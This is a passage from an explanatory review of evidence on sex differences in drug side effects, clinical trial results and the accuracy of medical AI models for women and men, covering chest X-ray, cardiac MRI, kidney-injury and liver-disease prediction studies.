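Zucker and Prendergast see zolpidem as one example of a general problem. They reviewed 86 drugs known to be processed differently by women and men, and for 76 of them women had higher blood levels or eliminated the drug more slowly. Because of how the drugs were selected, 76 out of 86 is not an estimate for drugs in general. For 88% of the 59 drugs with clinical data on adverse reactions, the sex with greater exposure to the drug also had more adverse reactions. They concluded that doctors often overmedicate women and should lower many doses.

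The 88% figure is less impressive than it looks. The pattern held for 96% of the drugs with greater exposure in women but only 29% of those with greater exposure in men, which works out to 50 of 52 drugs and 2 of 7. Ignoring blood levels and guessing that women would have more adverse reactions to every drug would have been right for at least 50 of the 59 drugs, or 85%. Exposure may well matter, but these numbers can't separate its effect from a general tendency for women to have, notice or report more adverse reactions.

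Zucker and Prendergast also repeat the common claim that women suffer adverse reactions nearly twice as often as men. In *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates*, Rushovich, Gompers and colleagues (2023) object that this claim is often based on databases of voluntary reports. They reanalysed the FDA's database to account for how many women and men use each drug. The adjustment matters because, for example, women were 63% of the US outpatients who got zolpidem from a pharmacy in 2011, so they would file 1.7 times as many reports as men even if both reported problems at the same rate. According to *Three maxims*, most of the apparent sex differences were close to zero after the adjustment.

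This objection doesn't invalidate all the evidence. Zucker and Prendergast acknowledge the flaw in the databases, and they relied on clinical studies where they could. They also cite cohort studies of 48 drugs, with more than 500,000 patients in all, in which women were 43% to 69% more likely than men to have an adverse reaction recorded by their general practitioner. Some of that gap could still reflect differences in how often women and men go to the doctor.

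### How often do treatments work differently?

Evidence on whether treatments work equally well in women and men is more reassuring. In *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2016) searched Cochrane reviews for analyses that split the results by sex. They found 109, each covering one treatment and one outcome, and 8 (7%) showed a statistically significant difference in effect between women and men. If no treatment worked differently, chance alone would produce five or six. Among the 162 individual trials with both sexes, 15 showed a significant difference, compared with about eight expected by chance.

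In four of the analyses, the first trial found a significant sex difference and later trials were available to check it, but none confirmed it. Two trials of home testing for chlamydia and gonorrhoea found significant sex differences in how many people used the tests, but in opposite directions.

One of the eight differences, in the results of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in people who had already had symptoms, did affect advice to doctors. Women had a lower risk of stroke than men without the operation, and a higher risk from the operation itself. For moderate narrowing, UpToDate, an online reference for doctors, suggested operating on men but not on women.

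These analyses could easily have missed modest differences. Half of them relied on a single trial with both sexes, and the median number of participants was 923. The hypothetical heart-attack trial in the previous section had 2,000 participants and would still have missed a large sex difference more than half the time.

That invented trial also illustrates the most common mistake in this literature. The drug's benefit was statistically significant in men but not in women, so a careless author might conclude that it works only in men, even though the difference between the sexes was not itself significant. *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* found 115 claims of a sex difference in the abstracts of published meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Only 27 claims had statistical support, and 29 made this mistake.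 In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined 200 studies that claimed a sex difference in the title, and fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence for it.

Pooling large trials gives a much more precise answer. The 2025 study by van der Bijl and colleagues combined results by sex from 66 heart trials run through a Dutch research network, with about 680,000 participants. The treatments reduced the risk of the main outcome by about 12% in men and 11% in women, and the confidence interval excludes an average difference of more than about 5%. Only 29% of the participants were women, but that is almost 200,000 people, and precision depends more on the number of women and how many of them have a heart attack or another outcome under study than on their share of participants.

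The same group's heart failure analysis found no sex difference in 78 drug trials. *Impact of female underrepresentation in trials investigating long-term pharmacologic therapy* (van der Bijl, Paulis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials of drugs that patients take after a heart attack or unstable angina, and also found no sex difference. In both analyses, trials with a larger share of women were no more likely to find that a drug worked differently in women and men.

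The results varied from trial to trial by little more than chance would predict, so the average is unlikely to hide large differences in opposite directions, with some drugs working much better in women and others much better in men. A stronger qualification is that these are relative effects. A drug that cuts risk by 12% prevents 24 heart attacks per 1,000 people whose risk is 20%, but only 12 per 1,000 people whose risk is 10%. If women start with a lower risk than men, they benefit less from a drug that cuts risk by the same percentage in both sexes.

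### What inclusion rules leave undone

The pooled studies are a good argument for publishing results by sex even when a trial is too small to interpret alone, because they were possible only where investigators had published such results. Of the 139 heart failure trials, 61 had no usable result by sex for the main outcome, although they had enrolled women. The missing results probably matter little for efficacy, because the other 78 trials included 81% of the patients.

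Only 42 of the heart failure trials reported how many patients had a serious adverse event, and van der Bijl and colleagues found that none of the 42 gave the figure separately for women and men. Separate figures would bear on whether women suffer more harm from the same dose, a point on which Zucker and Prendergast disagree with their critics. More than 80,000 women took part in the 139 trials, and the investigators must have known the sex of nearly every patient who had a serious adverse event.

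If a rule requires only inclusion, trials can recruit women without anyone learning from their results. Investigators in the heart failure trials could have closed that gap without enrolling more patients, by publishing separate results for women and men instead of one combined result.

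## Do models that read medical images and heart tracings perform differently for women and men?

Many of the trials in the previous section enrolled women but never compared their results with the men's. Researchers who study bias in medical imaging models make that comparison more often, since they usually examine sex and race. Most of their work concerns chest X-rays, according to Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*. Hospitals in the US, Spain and Vietnam have released large collections of chest X-rays that record the patient's sex.

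### The early findings

In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained models to read chest X-rays and varied the share of women in the training data. According to *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2023), the models were significantly less accurate for whichever sex was under-represented. Because Larrazabal's team controlled the mix of patients, their experiment is good evidence that a shortage of women can make a model worse for women, whereas comparing finished models can only show that a gap exists.

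A year later, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured how often models labelled chest X-rays as free of findings when they were not. This error was more common for patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the error rate differed by 12.2 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups.

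Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that chance would produce a difference of about 1.7 points between groups of that size, or 3.6 points after allowing for patients with several X-rays, so chance alone doesn't explain the 12.2-point difference. But the groups combined race with sex, so the figure doesn't measure the gap between women and men. Other researchers also objected in 2022 that differences in how common disease was and in the quality of the labels made the finding hard to interpret.

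Researchers can compare AUROC with the error rates to see whether a model is worse at telling sick women from healthy ones or merely gives all women lower scores, as in the invented example. A count of missed cases also can't distinguish between these two problems.

### Ranking and false alarms in 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues made that comparison with 702,206 images from ten public datasets. They used 13 public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and built each model by adding a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that converts the numbers into a score for one finding. Combining nine encoders with 13 chest findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, gave 117 chest X-ray models. Another eight models scored skin lesions for malignancy, and eight scored scans of the retina for glaucoma.

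The researchers set one threshold for each model so that it would flag 80% of the images with the finding in a separate validation set. They used the same threshold for every hospital and group of patients.

To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the researchers resampled the test patients at random 1,000 times. They kept each patient's images together because ten X-rays of one woman carry less information about women than single X-rays of ten women. To check the method, they shuffled the patients' recorded race so that no real difference between the groups remained. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in the false positive rate 52% of the time, while resampling whole patients found one about 5% of the time, the expected rate. Studies that treated images as independent may therefore have reported some gaps that were only noise.

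Within single hospitals, the sexes differed far more often in false alarms than in AUROC. The table shows how many of the chest X-ray models had a statistically significant gap between women and men:

| Dataset | Models tested | Gap in AUROC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 54 | 8 | 46 |
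| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The only significant gaps in AUROC between women and men were in PadChest. Seven of the eight were in models for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), whose AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. The other was in a model for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). These results don't suggest that women's X-rays are generally harder for these models to read, because we would then expect a lower AUROC for women in most hospitals.

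The false-alarm gaps mostly look like the effect of shifted scores in the invented example. In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed cases in 102 of the 117 models, compared with about 59 expected if the two rates were unrelated. In CheXpert, the same was true of 87 models.

No gap appeared in NIH ChestX-ray14, but a real one would be harder to detect there because the test set has few patients. Its 25,596 images come from only 2,797 patients, about nine images each, compared with 11,179 patients in MIMIC-CXR.

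These counts also don't show how large the gaps are. For race, Lotfinia and colleagues report a median gap in MIMIC-CXR of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, between the groups with the most and the fewest. For sex, they report how many gaps were statistically significant, and with thousands of patients a small gap can be significant. A hospital also can't learn from the counts whether its female patients would get more or fewer false alarms than men.

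### Skin, eyes and age

The skin models showed the same pattern. None had a significant AUROC gap between women and men, but sensitivity differed by sex in seven of the eight models and the false positive rate differed in five. The retinal models showed no significant sex differences on any measure.

Age made more difference than sex. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models differed significantly in AUROC between age groups, and 116 differed in false positive rate. In the retinal models, the age groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates were typically 42 percentage points apart. Changing the threshold can't fully fix a model that ranks some age groups' images less well, so for age the model itself often needs work. The same test detected differences in ranking between age groups, which makes it harder to dismiss the findings on sex as a failure of the method.

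Lotfinia and colleagues warn, however, that a difference that isn't significant "has not been shown to be absent". When they averaged the AUROC gap between women and men across hospitals, it typically had to exceed about 0.035 to be distinguishable from chance, even before they corrected for testing many models. A gap of that size would matter to patients. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 in men and 0.815 in women, its scores follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and the hospital accepts false alarms in 20% of healthy patients of each sex. The model would then find about 7 more of every 100 cases in men than in women.

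The study's 117 models also do not amount to 117 independent tests, because they share test patients and many share an encoder. Developers often train the whole network for the task, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not. They also set the threshold with a uniform statistical rule that did not account for the harm a missed fracture or a missed pneumonia would do to the patient.

### Why another study found better results for men

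Rafferty and Rajan (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a DenseNet-161 network separately on several of the same collections and reported that it performed better for men in all three that recorded sex. The figures below are averages over six labels, one of which is "no finding". The false positive rates were calculated from the published specificities.

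| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the data | 34% | 45% | 53% |
| AUROC, women | 0.798 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| AUROC, men | 0.853 | 0.933 | 0.958 |
| Sensitivity, women | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Sensitivity, men | 75% | 89% | 75% |
| False positive rate, women | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate, men | 20% | 22% | 21% |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In CheXpert and PadChest, DenseNet-161 had slightly higher sensitivity for women than for men, meaning it missed a slightly smaller share of women's cases, but it also had a much higher false positive rate for women. Both differences are expected when the two groups share a threshold and one group's scores are higher.

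But a shift in scores can't explain the gaps in AUROC, which range from 0.032 to 0.055. Lotfinia and colleagues would probably have detected gaps at the upper end of that range if their own models had them consistently.

Chance may account for some of the difference. Rafferty and Rajan gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for the comparison by sex. Their PadChest data had only 48 X-rays with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and they kept a tenth of the patients for testing, so the test set probably had about five of these X-rays, divided between women and men. Because each of the six labels counts equally in the average, an AUROC gap of 0.27 for pneumothorax alone would produce the whole PadChest gap of 0.045. With two or three cases in each sex, a gap that large could easily occur by chance.

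Their CheXpert result is harder to dismiss because none of the six labels was so rare, but they would have tested on about 1,400 X-rays, compared with 29,318 for Lotfinia and colleagues. Yongshuo Zong and colleagues also found almost no gap in CheXpert in a 2023 benchmark, which Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined. For the label "no finding", the women's and men's AUROCs differed by 0.0002 in CheXpert and by 0.014 in MIMIC-CXR.

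The studies also trained their models differently. Rafferty and Rajan had about 11,000 CheXpert images for training, of which perhaps 4,000 showed women. Lotfinia and colleagues combined training images from several hospitals, up to 100,000 for each model, and most of their encoders had already been trained on other images. If a shortage of women in the training data harms a model, the harm would be greater with the smaller training set, so both results could be correct for the models tested. But a shortage of women can't explain the gap in PadChest, where women were the majority.

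Age could also explain some of the gap between women and men if the women in the test set were younger. In CheXpert, the AUROC was only 0.60 for patients under 40, compared with 0.88 for those aged 40 to 64, and Rafferty and Rajan did not compare women and men of the same age.

Lotfinia and colleagues have the stronger evidence on whether chest X-ray models generally rank women's images less well, because they tested many models on far more patients and estimated what chance would produce. But a developer who trains a network on one hospital's X-rays could still get a result like Rafferty and Rajan's.

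### Outlining the heart on MRI scans

Some imaging models take measurements instead of detecting disease. In cardiac MRI, a model can outline the heart's chambers so that doctors can calculate how much blood the heart pumps. Researchers usually grade the outline with the Dice score, which measures how much it overlaps with an expert's outline. The score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two outlined areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

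In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022), Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a widely used network, on scans of 4,410 healthy volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. About half of the volunteers were women. On scans of another 1,250 volunteers, the model's average Dice score was 91.3% for women and 91.4% for men, so they concluded that it had no sex bias.

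Their other measurements were less clear-cut. Doctors use the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in a chamber that the heart pumps out with each beat. For the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, the model's figure was off by an average of 2.9 percentage points in women and 2.1 in men. For the right ventricle, the errors were 4.1 and 3.1 points. Both differences between the sexes were statistically significant.

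Women's smaller hearts may be part of the reason. The model's estimates of the blood remaining in the left ventricle after a beat were off by about 2.1 ml per square metre of body surface in both sexes. But the full ventricle held 72 ml per square metre in the average woman and 82 ml in the average man, so the same error changes the ejection fraction by about 2.9 points for her and 2.6 points for him. That difference accounts for less than half of the gap. Reporting only Dice scores by sex would have hidden the gap in ejection fraction error, even though ejection fraction is the number doctors use.

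In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, the same research group (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether the mix of women and men in the training data matters. They trained nnU-Net on five sets of 176 people, with the share of women rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and tested each version on 42 women and 42 men. The Dice scores never differed significantly by sex. Even the version trained only on men scored 0.955 on women and 0.954 on men. One clinical measure did differ, because the models consistently underestimated how much blood women's right ventricles held after a beat.

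In the 2023 study, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with four network designs and matched the training groups by age. nnU-Net again showed no gap between women and men. The other three designs (U-Net, Swin-Unet and DeepLabv3+) outlined men's hearts significantly better than women's, both when men were the majority in the training data and when the numbers were equal. U-Net had the largest gaps, at 0.024 to 0.042.

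Lee and colleagues concluded that including more of an under-represented group improves the results for that group, but their figures for sex only partly support this. Among the three designs with a gap, only DeepLabv3+ had scores for women that clearly rose with the share of women in the training data. Women's scores hardly changed in Swin-Unet and fell slightly in U-Net. Adding women narrowed the gap in those two mainly because men's scores got worse. A developer could therefore achieve equal scores without improving the model for women, which is a good reason to publish the score for each sex and not just the difference.

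### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram traces the heart's electrical activity. Women's and men's tracings differ enough that doctors use different cut-offs. Under the Cornell criterion, for example, two waves with a combined height above 28 mm in men, or above 20 mm in women, are a sign of thickened heart muscle. Using 28 mm for everyone would miss more women with the condition, while using 20 mm would falsely flag more men.

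AI models pick up such differences too. A model can tell women from men by their electrocardiograms with an AUROC of about 0.93, although the accuracy falls as patients get older. A model for heart disease could therefore plausibly give women and men different scores for reasons unrelated to whether they are sick. But a model that recognises a patient's sex may still detect disease equally well in both sexes, so developers need to test directly for gaps in detecting each disease. They also shouldn't assume that the findings on chest X-rays apply to electrocardiograms, because breast tissue, X-ray angle and labelling software affect electrocardiograms differently or not at all.

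### What causes the gaps?

The best-supported account of where the gaps in chest X-ray models appear is that they arise when the same threshold is applied to women and men. This explanation is incomplete, because a shared threshold causes unequal error rates only if the scores of women and men already differ for some other reason. Moving the threshold for one sex would trade missed cases against false alarms, as in the invented example.

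Matteo Haupt and colleagues in Oldenburg found a similar trade-off when they changed how they trained a pneumonia model on a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope reported that their method reduced disparities between women and men without significantly harming overall performance, but that improving one measure of fairness widened another gap.

Models can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and the scores may shift because the models use it as a shortcut. MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research into such shortcuts. If most of the training patients with a collapsed lung were men, a model could learn to give every man a somewhat higher score for that condition. This would raise both sensitivity and false alarms in men without changing the AUROC within either sex. The mechanism fits the pattern Lotfinia and colleagues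 found, but showing that their models work this way would take a separate experiment.

Scarce training data is the underlying cause with the best experimental support, which comes mainly from Larrazabal and colleagues and, to a lesser extent, from the heart MRI studies. The effect depends heavily on the model, since nnU-Net did as well on women after training only on men. Large amounts of data don't guarantee equal performance. Health Imaging's *AI shows bias based on race and sex* describes a model that was first trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and still showed bias by both race and sex.

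Lotfinia and colleagues tested a related idea for race by training some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. The typical racial gap in false alarms within hospitals was no smaller, at 9.6 points compared with 8.9 with the original mix. An untrained encoder with random settings led to a gap of 9.3 points, so the encoder's training data did not cause the racial gaps. However, the researchers fitted the final step of every model to X-rays that were not balanced by race, and they did not run the same experiment for sex.

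Anatomy is a better-supported explanation for the differences in performance between women and men in heart MRI than in chest X-rays. Women's smaller ventricles plausibly magnify errors in the ejection fraction, as the calculation above shows. In chest X-rays, breast tissue can change the image, as Lee and colleagues noted in 2022. If the tissue often hid signs of disease, models should be worse at ranking sick women above healthy women than at doing the same for men, but Lotfinia and colleagues found no general sign of that. Breast tissue could still shift the scores of sick and healthy women alike, for instance by making the lungs look cloudier. Error rates would then differ between women and men at the same threshold, even if the models ranked both equally well.

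The position in which a patient is X-rayed seems to explain little of the gap by sex. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, while patients who can stand usually have the X-ray taken from behind. If one sex had more bedside X-rays, a model might appear to treat women and men differently when it was actually responding to the position. William Lotter found in 2024 that using a separate threshold for each position reduced a racial gap in missed findings. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared women and men within the same hospital, X-ray position and age band, at least 101 of the 117 models still had a significant gap in false alarms. Other differences in how X-rays are taken, such as exposure settings, could still contribute.

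Errors in the labels are the least tested explanation. The large public collections mostly get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports and sometimes misreads "no sign of pneumonia" as a diagnosis of pneumonia. When Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels overall. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the 120 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of those. The sample included as many images of rare conditions as of common ones, so it doesn't give the error rate for the whole collection.

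Such errors could create an apparent gap even if the software and the model both worked equally well for women and men. Suppose that 5% of women and 10% of men have a disease, and that the software labels every case correctly but also gives the disease label to 5% of healthy people. About half of the women with the label would be healthy, compared with 31% of the men. Suppose also that a model flags 80% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't, whatever their sex. Measured against the faulty labels, its sensitivity would be 46% in women and 58% in men. Rafferty and Rajan did not report how often the labels were wrong for each sex, so we don't know how large this effect is in the real collections. To measure it, radiologists would have to check the labels of enough women and men to compare the error rates.

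## Do models that predict illness from patient records perform differently for women and men?

A patient record contains only the tests that staff ordered, the diagnoses that doctors made and the treatments they gave, whereas an X-ray shows a patient's lungs whatever the doctor suspects. If doctors investigate or treat women differently from men, a model trained on records can learn those differences along with the signs of disease.

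### The veterans' kidney model

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients and can be fatal. They built it from the records of 703,782 adults. The model flagged 55.8% of episodes among hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every correct one.

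The researchers acknowledged that Google's model for predicting kidney disease performed worse for women, who made up only 6.38% of the patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. Cao's dissertation *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that the model's sensitivity was 44.8% in women and 56.0% in men. The overall sensitivity of 55.8% was close to the figure for men but 11 percentage points too high for women.

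Women in the VA data that Cao used developed kidney injury in 6.0% of hospital stays, compared with 10.7% for men. That difference alone could lower the model's sensitivity in women at a shared threshold, so the gap in sensitivity doesn't prove that the model was worse at telling which women were at risk. It helps to compare AUROCs as well.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, and the dissertation gives the full results. They could not test DeepMind's main model because it was not public, and the VA's computers lacked the processors to train a similar neural network efficiently. They instead reconstructed an approximate version of a simpler model DeepMind had also tried, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so headlines about Google's AI describe this reconstruction.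 The reconstruction's AUROC for predicting any kidney injury in veterans was 0.82, while DeepMind had reported 0.889 for its own tree model.

The team used the records of 278,813 veterans, 94% of them men, who entered 118 VA hospitals between October 2016 and September 2017. The model took the patient's sex as an input and, every six hours, estimated the risk for the next 48 hours. The researchers then tested it on 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2016 and 2020, about half of them by women. They then trained the model further on some of the Michigan data, adding 10 trees to the original 160, and tested it again on patients whose data had not been used in training.

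The table shows the AUROCs. Severe injury means that the patient needed dialysis, or that their level of creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally clear, more than tripled or reached 4 mg per decilitre.

| | Original, women | Original, men | Retrained, women | Retrained, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, any injury | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Veterans, severe injury | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.828 |
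| Michigan, any injury | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| Michigan, severe injury | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The best evidence of a gap is the original model's result for severe kidney injury at Michigan. The test data there included roughly 700 stays in which women developed severe injury, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.064. But for kidney injury of any severity, the model ranked patients by risk as accurately among Michigan's women as among its men, though it was trained almost entirely on men. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, is therefore too broad in describing models trained on the veterans' data as underperforming in women.

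The gap among veterans is twice as large for severe injury, but much less certain. Only 94 women in the VA dataset developed severe injury, and about 19 of them would have been in the test set, which held a fifth of the patients. Cao's 95% confidence interval for the women's AUROC, 0.652 to 0.770, treats 88 six-hourly predictions as independent, although they came from far fewer women. If each woman's predictions were so alike that they counted only once, the interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.84 and just reach the men's AUROC. The right interval is between these two.

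### Did retraining close the gap?

Retraining on Michigan's patients cut the gap for severe injury at Michigan from 0.064 to 0.030 and improved the predictions for both sexes. Among veterans, the gap grew from 0.128 to 0.138. Cao concluded that a shortage of women in the training data could not fully explain the gap, because the retrained model had learned from many more women and still did badly for women veterans.

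This conclusion may be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. A change of 0.01 means little when it rests on about 19 women. The extra data on women also came from Michigan, not from veterans. To find out whether a shortage of women veterans caused the gap, researchers would have to add data from more women veterans.

The improvement at Michigan is also hard to attribute to the better balance of women and men. For moderate or severe injury, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in women and from 0.66 to 0.82 in men. Most of that gain probably came from learning how one hospital's patients and records differ from the VA's.

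Cao suspects that the VA treats women differently in ways that make their kidney injuries harder to predict. The team also tested whether the gap arose because women veterans differ from Michigan's women as patients. They resampled Michigan's women to match the veterans on average age, the share who were white, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The retrained model's AUROC for severe injury in the matched group was 0.856, about the same as for all of Michigan's women and far above the 0.691 for women veterans, so those four characteristics don't explain the gap. But the team did not directly measure differences in care, and Cao acknowledges that the small number of cases among women veterans could have distorted the result.

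Differences in care between women and men are common in other settings. O'Malley (2026) reviewed 41 papers on how women and men were treated. Of the 29 case series that adjusted for other factors, 25 found a significant difference. Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find a difference. The review also doesn't establish how women with kidney injury are treated at the VA.

Calibration differed by sex too. For any injury among veterans, the original model's predicted risks were off by an average of 0.43 percentage points in women and 0.21 in men. The error in women is large, given that the model should have been predicting injury in 2.0% of the six-hour periods. The model overestimated women's risk, which would make it catch more of their cases, although Cao suggests that the overestimate could fit with the lower sensitivity of DeepMind's model in women. At Michigan the errors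 were almost equal, at 0.67 points for women and 0.64 for men.

Fierce Biotech reported that when the retest came out, DeepMind's model was not in widespread use and the VA said it was still studying the models. These results therefore did not describe harm to patients from a system in everyday use.

### Missed liver disease

The Indian Liver Patient Dataset has been public since 2012, and developers have used it to build many models that detect liver disease from blood tests. It covers 583 patients, 142 of them women, and is much smaller than the kidney data. Researchers rebuilt four types of published model and split the results by sex, which the earlier papers had not done.

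All four models missed a larger share of women's cases than men's. The smallest gap was 2.6 percentage points, and the largest were for logistic regression (24.1) and random forests (21.0), the two methods that earlier papers had rated most effective. This pattern was hard to see from accuracy alone, because women also had fewer false alarms, which partly offset the missed cases. Random forests were about 3 points more accurate for men, while the support vector machine was about 3 points more accurate for women.

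The researchers also balanced the training data by adding synthetic records for women, which a program creates by blending the records of similar real women. Overall accuracy rose for all four methods. But when the researchers also had the most useful blood tests selected automatically from the balanced data, the share of cases the models missed was still 10 to 23 percentage points higher for women than for men.

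One possible cause is that the same blood test means different things in women and men. The researchers cite evidence that albumin, a protein made by the liver, predicts death better in men, and that liver injury can produce milder changes in women's blood than in men's. A model trained mainly on data from men could therefore overlook sick women.

The small dataset limits how far these results apply. Each test used 30% of the patients, including about 43 women, some of them without liver disease. The researchers repeated the split 100 times and reported averages, but every split drew on the same 142 women. The larger gaps are probably not due to chance, but a gap of 2.6 points could easily be. Also, 71% of the patients had liver disease, a far higher share than among a family doctor's patients, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary screening.

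### Two old heart datasets

Straw used the same approach for heart disease in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024). Only three of the 60 papers on heart failure models that Straw reviewed in full pointed out performance differences between the sexes. Straw then rebuilt published random forest models from two open datasets.

One dataset covers 299 heart failure patients treated in Pakistan in 2015, including 105 women. The models predict death rather than a diagnosis, so a missed case is a patient who died but was predicted to survive. The rebuilt model missed 36% of deaths among women and 28% among men. Straw reports that this gap is statistically significant.

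That significance test is misleading because it treats 100 reshuffles of the same 299 patients as separate evidence. Only 34 of the women died, so a typical test set would have included about ten of them, and a single missed death would change the women's rate by 10 points. Even if the model had been tested once on every patient, chance would produce a gap this large nearly half the time.

The coronary artery disease dataset is larger but much older. Straw calls it the Cleveland dataset, which is a collection of 303 patients from the 1980s, but the training set alone had 522 patients. That was 70% of the data, so the total must have been about 746, probably including patients from other hospitals of the same period. The model missed 25% of the cases in women and 13% in men. Doctors now have different tests and treatments, so a model trained on today's patients may not show the same gap.

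Straw's figures also can't show whether the model was worse at ranking women by risk or only gave them lower scores. The paper reports an AUROC 3.86 points higher for men. But sensitivity was 11.66 points higher for men and specificity was 3.94 points lower, so the average of the two was also exactly 3.86 points higher. The other AUROC gaps match in the same way, so the paper's "AUROC" appears to be the average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. The gap could be different at another threshold.

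Adding synthetic records of women to balance the training data seemed to reverse the gap between women and men in missed coronary cases. The model then missed 5% of the women's cases and 12% of the men's. But in the heart failure data, balancing made the model miss 85% of the women's deaths and 67% of the men's.

Neither result is safe to rely on. About 32% of the real women with heart failure died, so a model that missed 85% of those deaths would be wrong about at least 27% of the women, and its accuracy could not exceed 73%. Straw reports 78%. Deaths must therefore have been rarer among the women in the test sets than among the real women, most likely because the test sets included synthetic women. If the coronary test sets did too, the 5% partly measures how well the model performs on synthetic patients. Straw also points out that synthetic patients give a model no new information, and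 calls for larger studies.

### Studies that found no gap or better results for women

*An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) tested more directly whether a kidney model needs to learn from both sexes. It trained decision trees and a neural network on intensive care patients of one sex and tested them on the other. The performance measure tends to be higher where kidney injury is more common, so the study adjusted for how common it was in each group. After that adjustment, neither type of model had trouble transferring between women and men. The models did worse mainly for patients aged 16 to 30.

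Intensive care staff monitor nearly all patients closely, so differences in care may affect the records less. If so, the result would be compatible with Cao's explanation for the gap among veterans, but it is a reason to doubt that a mostly male training set always produces a worse model for women.

Models can also perform better for women. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2025) covers patients with a bulge in the body's main artery. The general model had a higher AUROC for women in all five splits of the data, averaging 0.80 for women and 0.72 for men.

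The pooled AUROC for women and men together was 0.86, higher than for either sex alone. This can happen if the outcome is more common in one sex and the model gives that sex higher scores, because the pooled AUROC also compares women with men. A doctor who saw only the pooled figure would have overestimated how well the model performed for both women and men.

Models trained for one sex alone did better still, with average AUROCs of 0.87 for women and 0.82 for men. But the researchers tested them on different patients from those used to test the general model, and the published percentages suggest that each test of the general model included only 29 to 37 women. That is too few to tell whether separate models are worthwhile.

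Results for kidney injury and aneurysms also can't be assumed to hold for other conditions. A hospital that wants to predict sepsis or strokes would have to check the models for those conditions separately.

### When the records miss more women

All these comparisons assume that the records correctly identify who was ill. This is a problem if doctors miss a disease more often in women. Straw cites research in which the standard criteria for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, missed one in five heart attacks in women. A dataset built from those diagnoses would list some women who had heart attacks as healthy.

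Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 60 of the sick women and 90 of the sick men. A model trained on these records flags 80% of the diagnosed patients of each sex. It flags only 20% of the sick patients who are undiagnosed, because their symptoms and test results look less like those of the patients it learned to recognise. It also flags 10% of healthy people.

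| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 60 | 90 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 48 | 72 |
| Undiagnosed but flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Sensitivity, according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, according to the records | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| True sensitivity | 56% | 74% |

The model misses 44 sick women and 26 sick men, but an evaluator who compares it with the records finds the same sensitivity in both sexes and almost the same false positive rate. Checking calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model predicts an average risk of 6% for women and 9% for men, it matches the records exactly, although the true risk is 10% for both.

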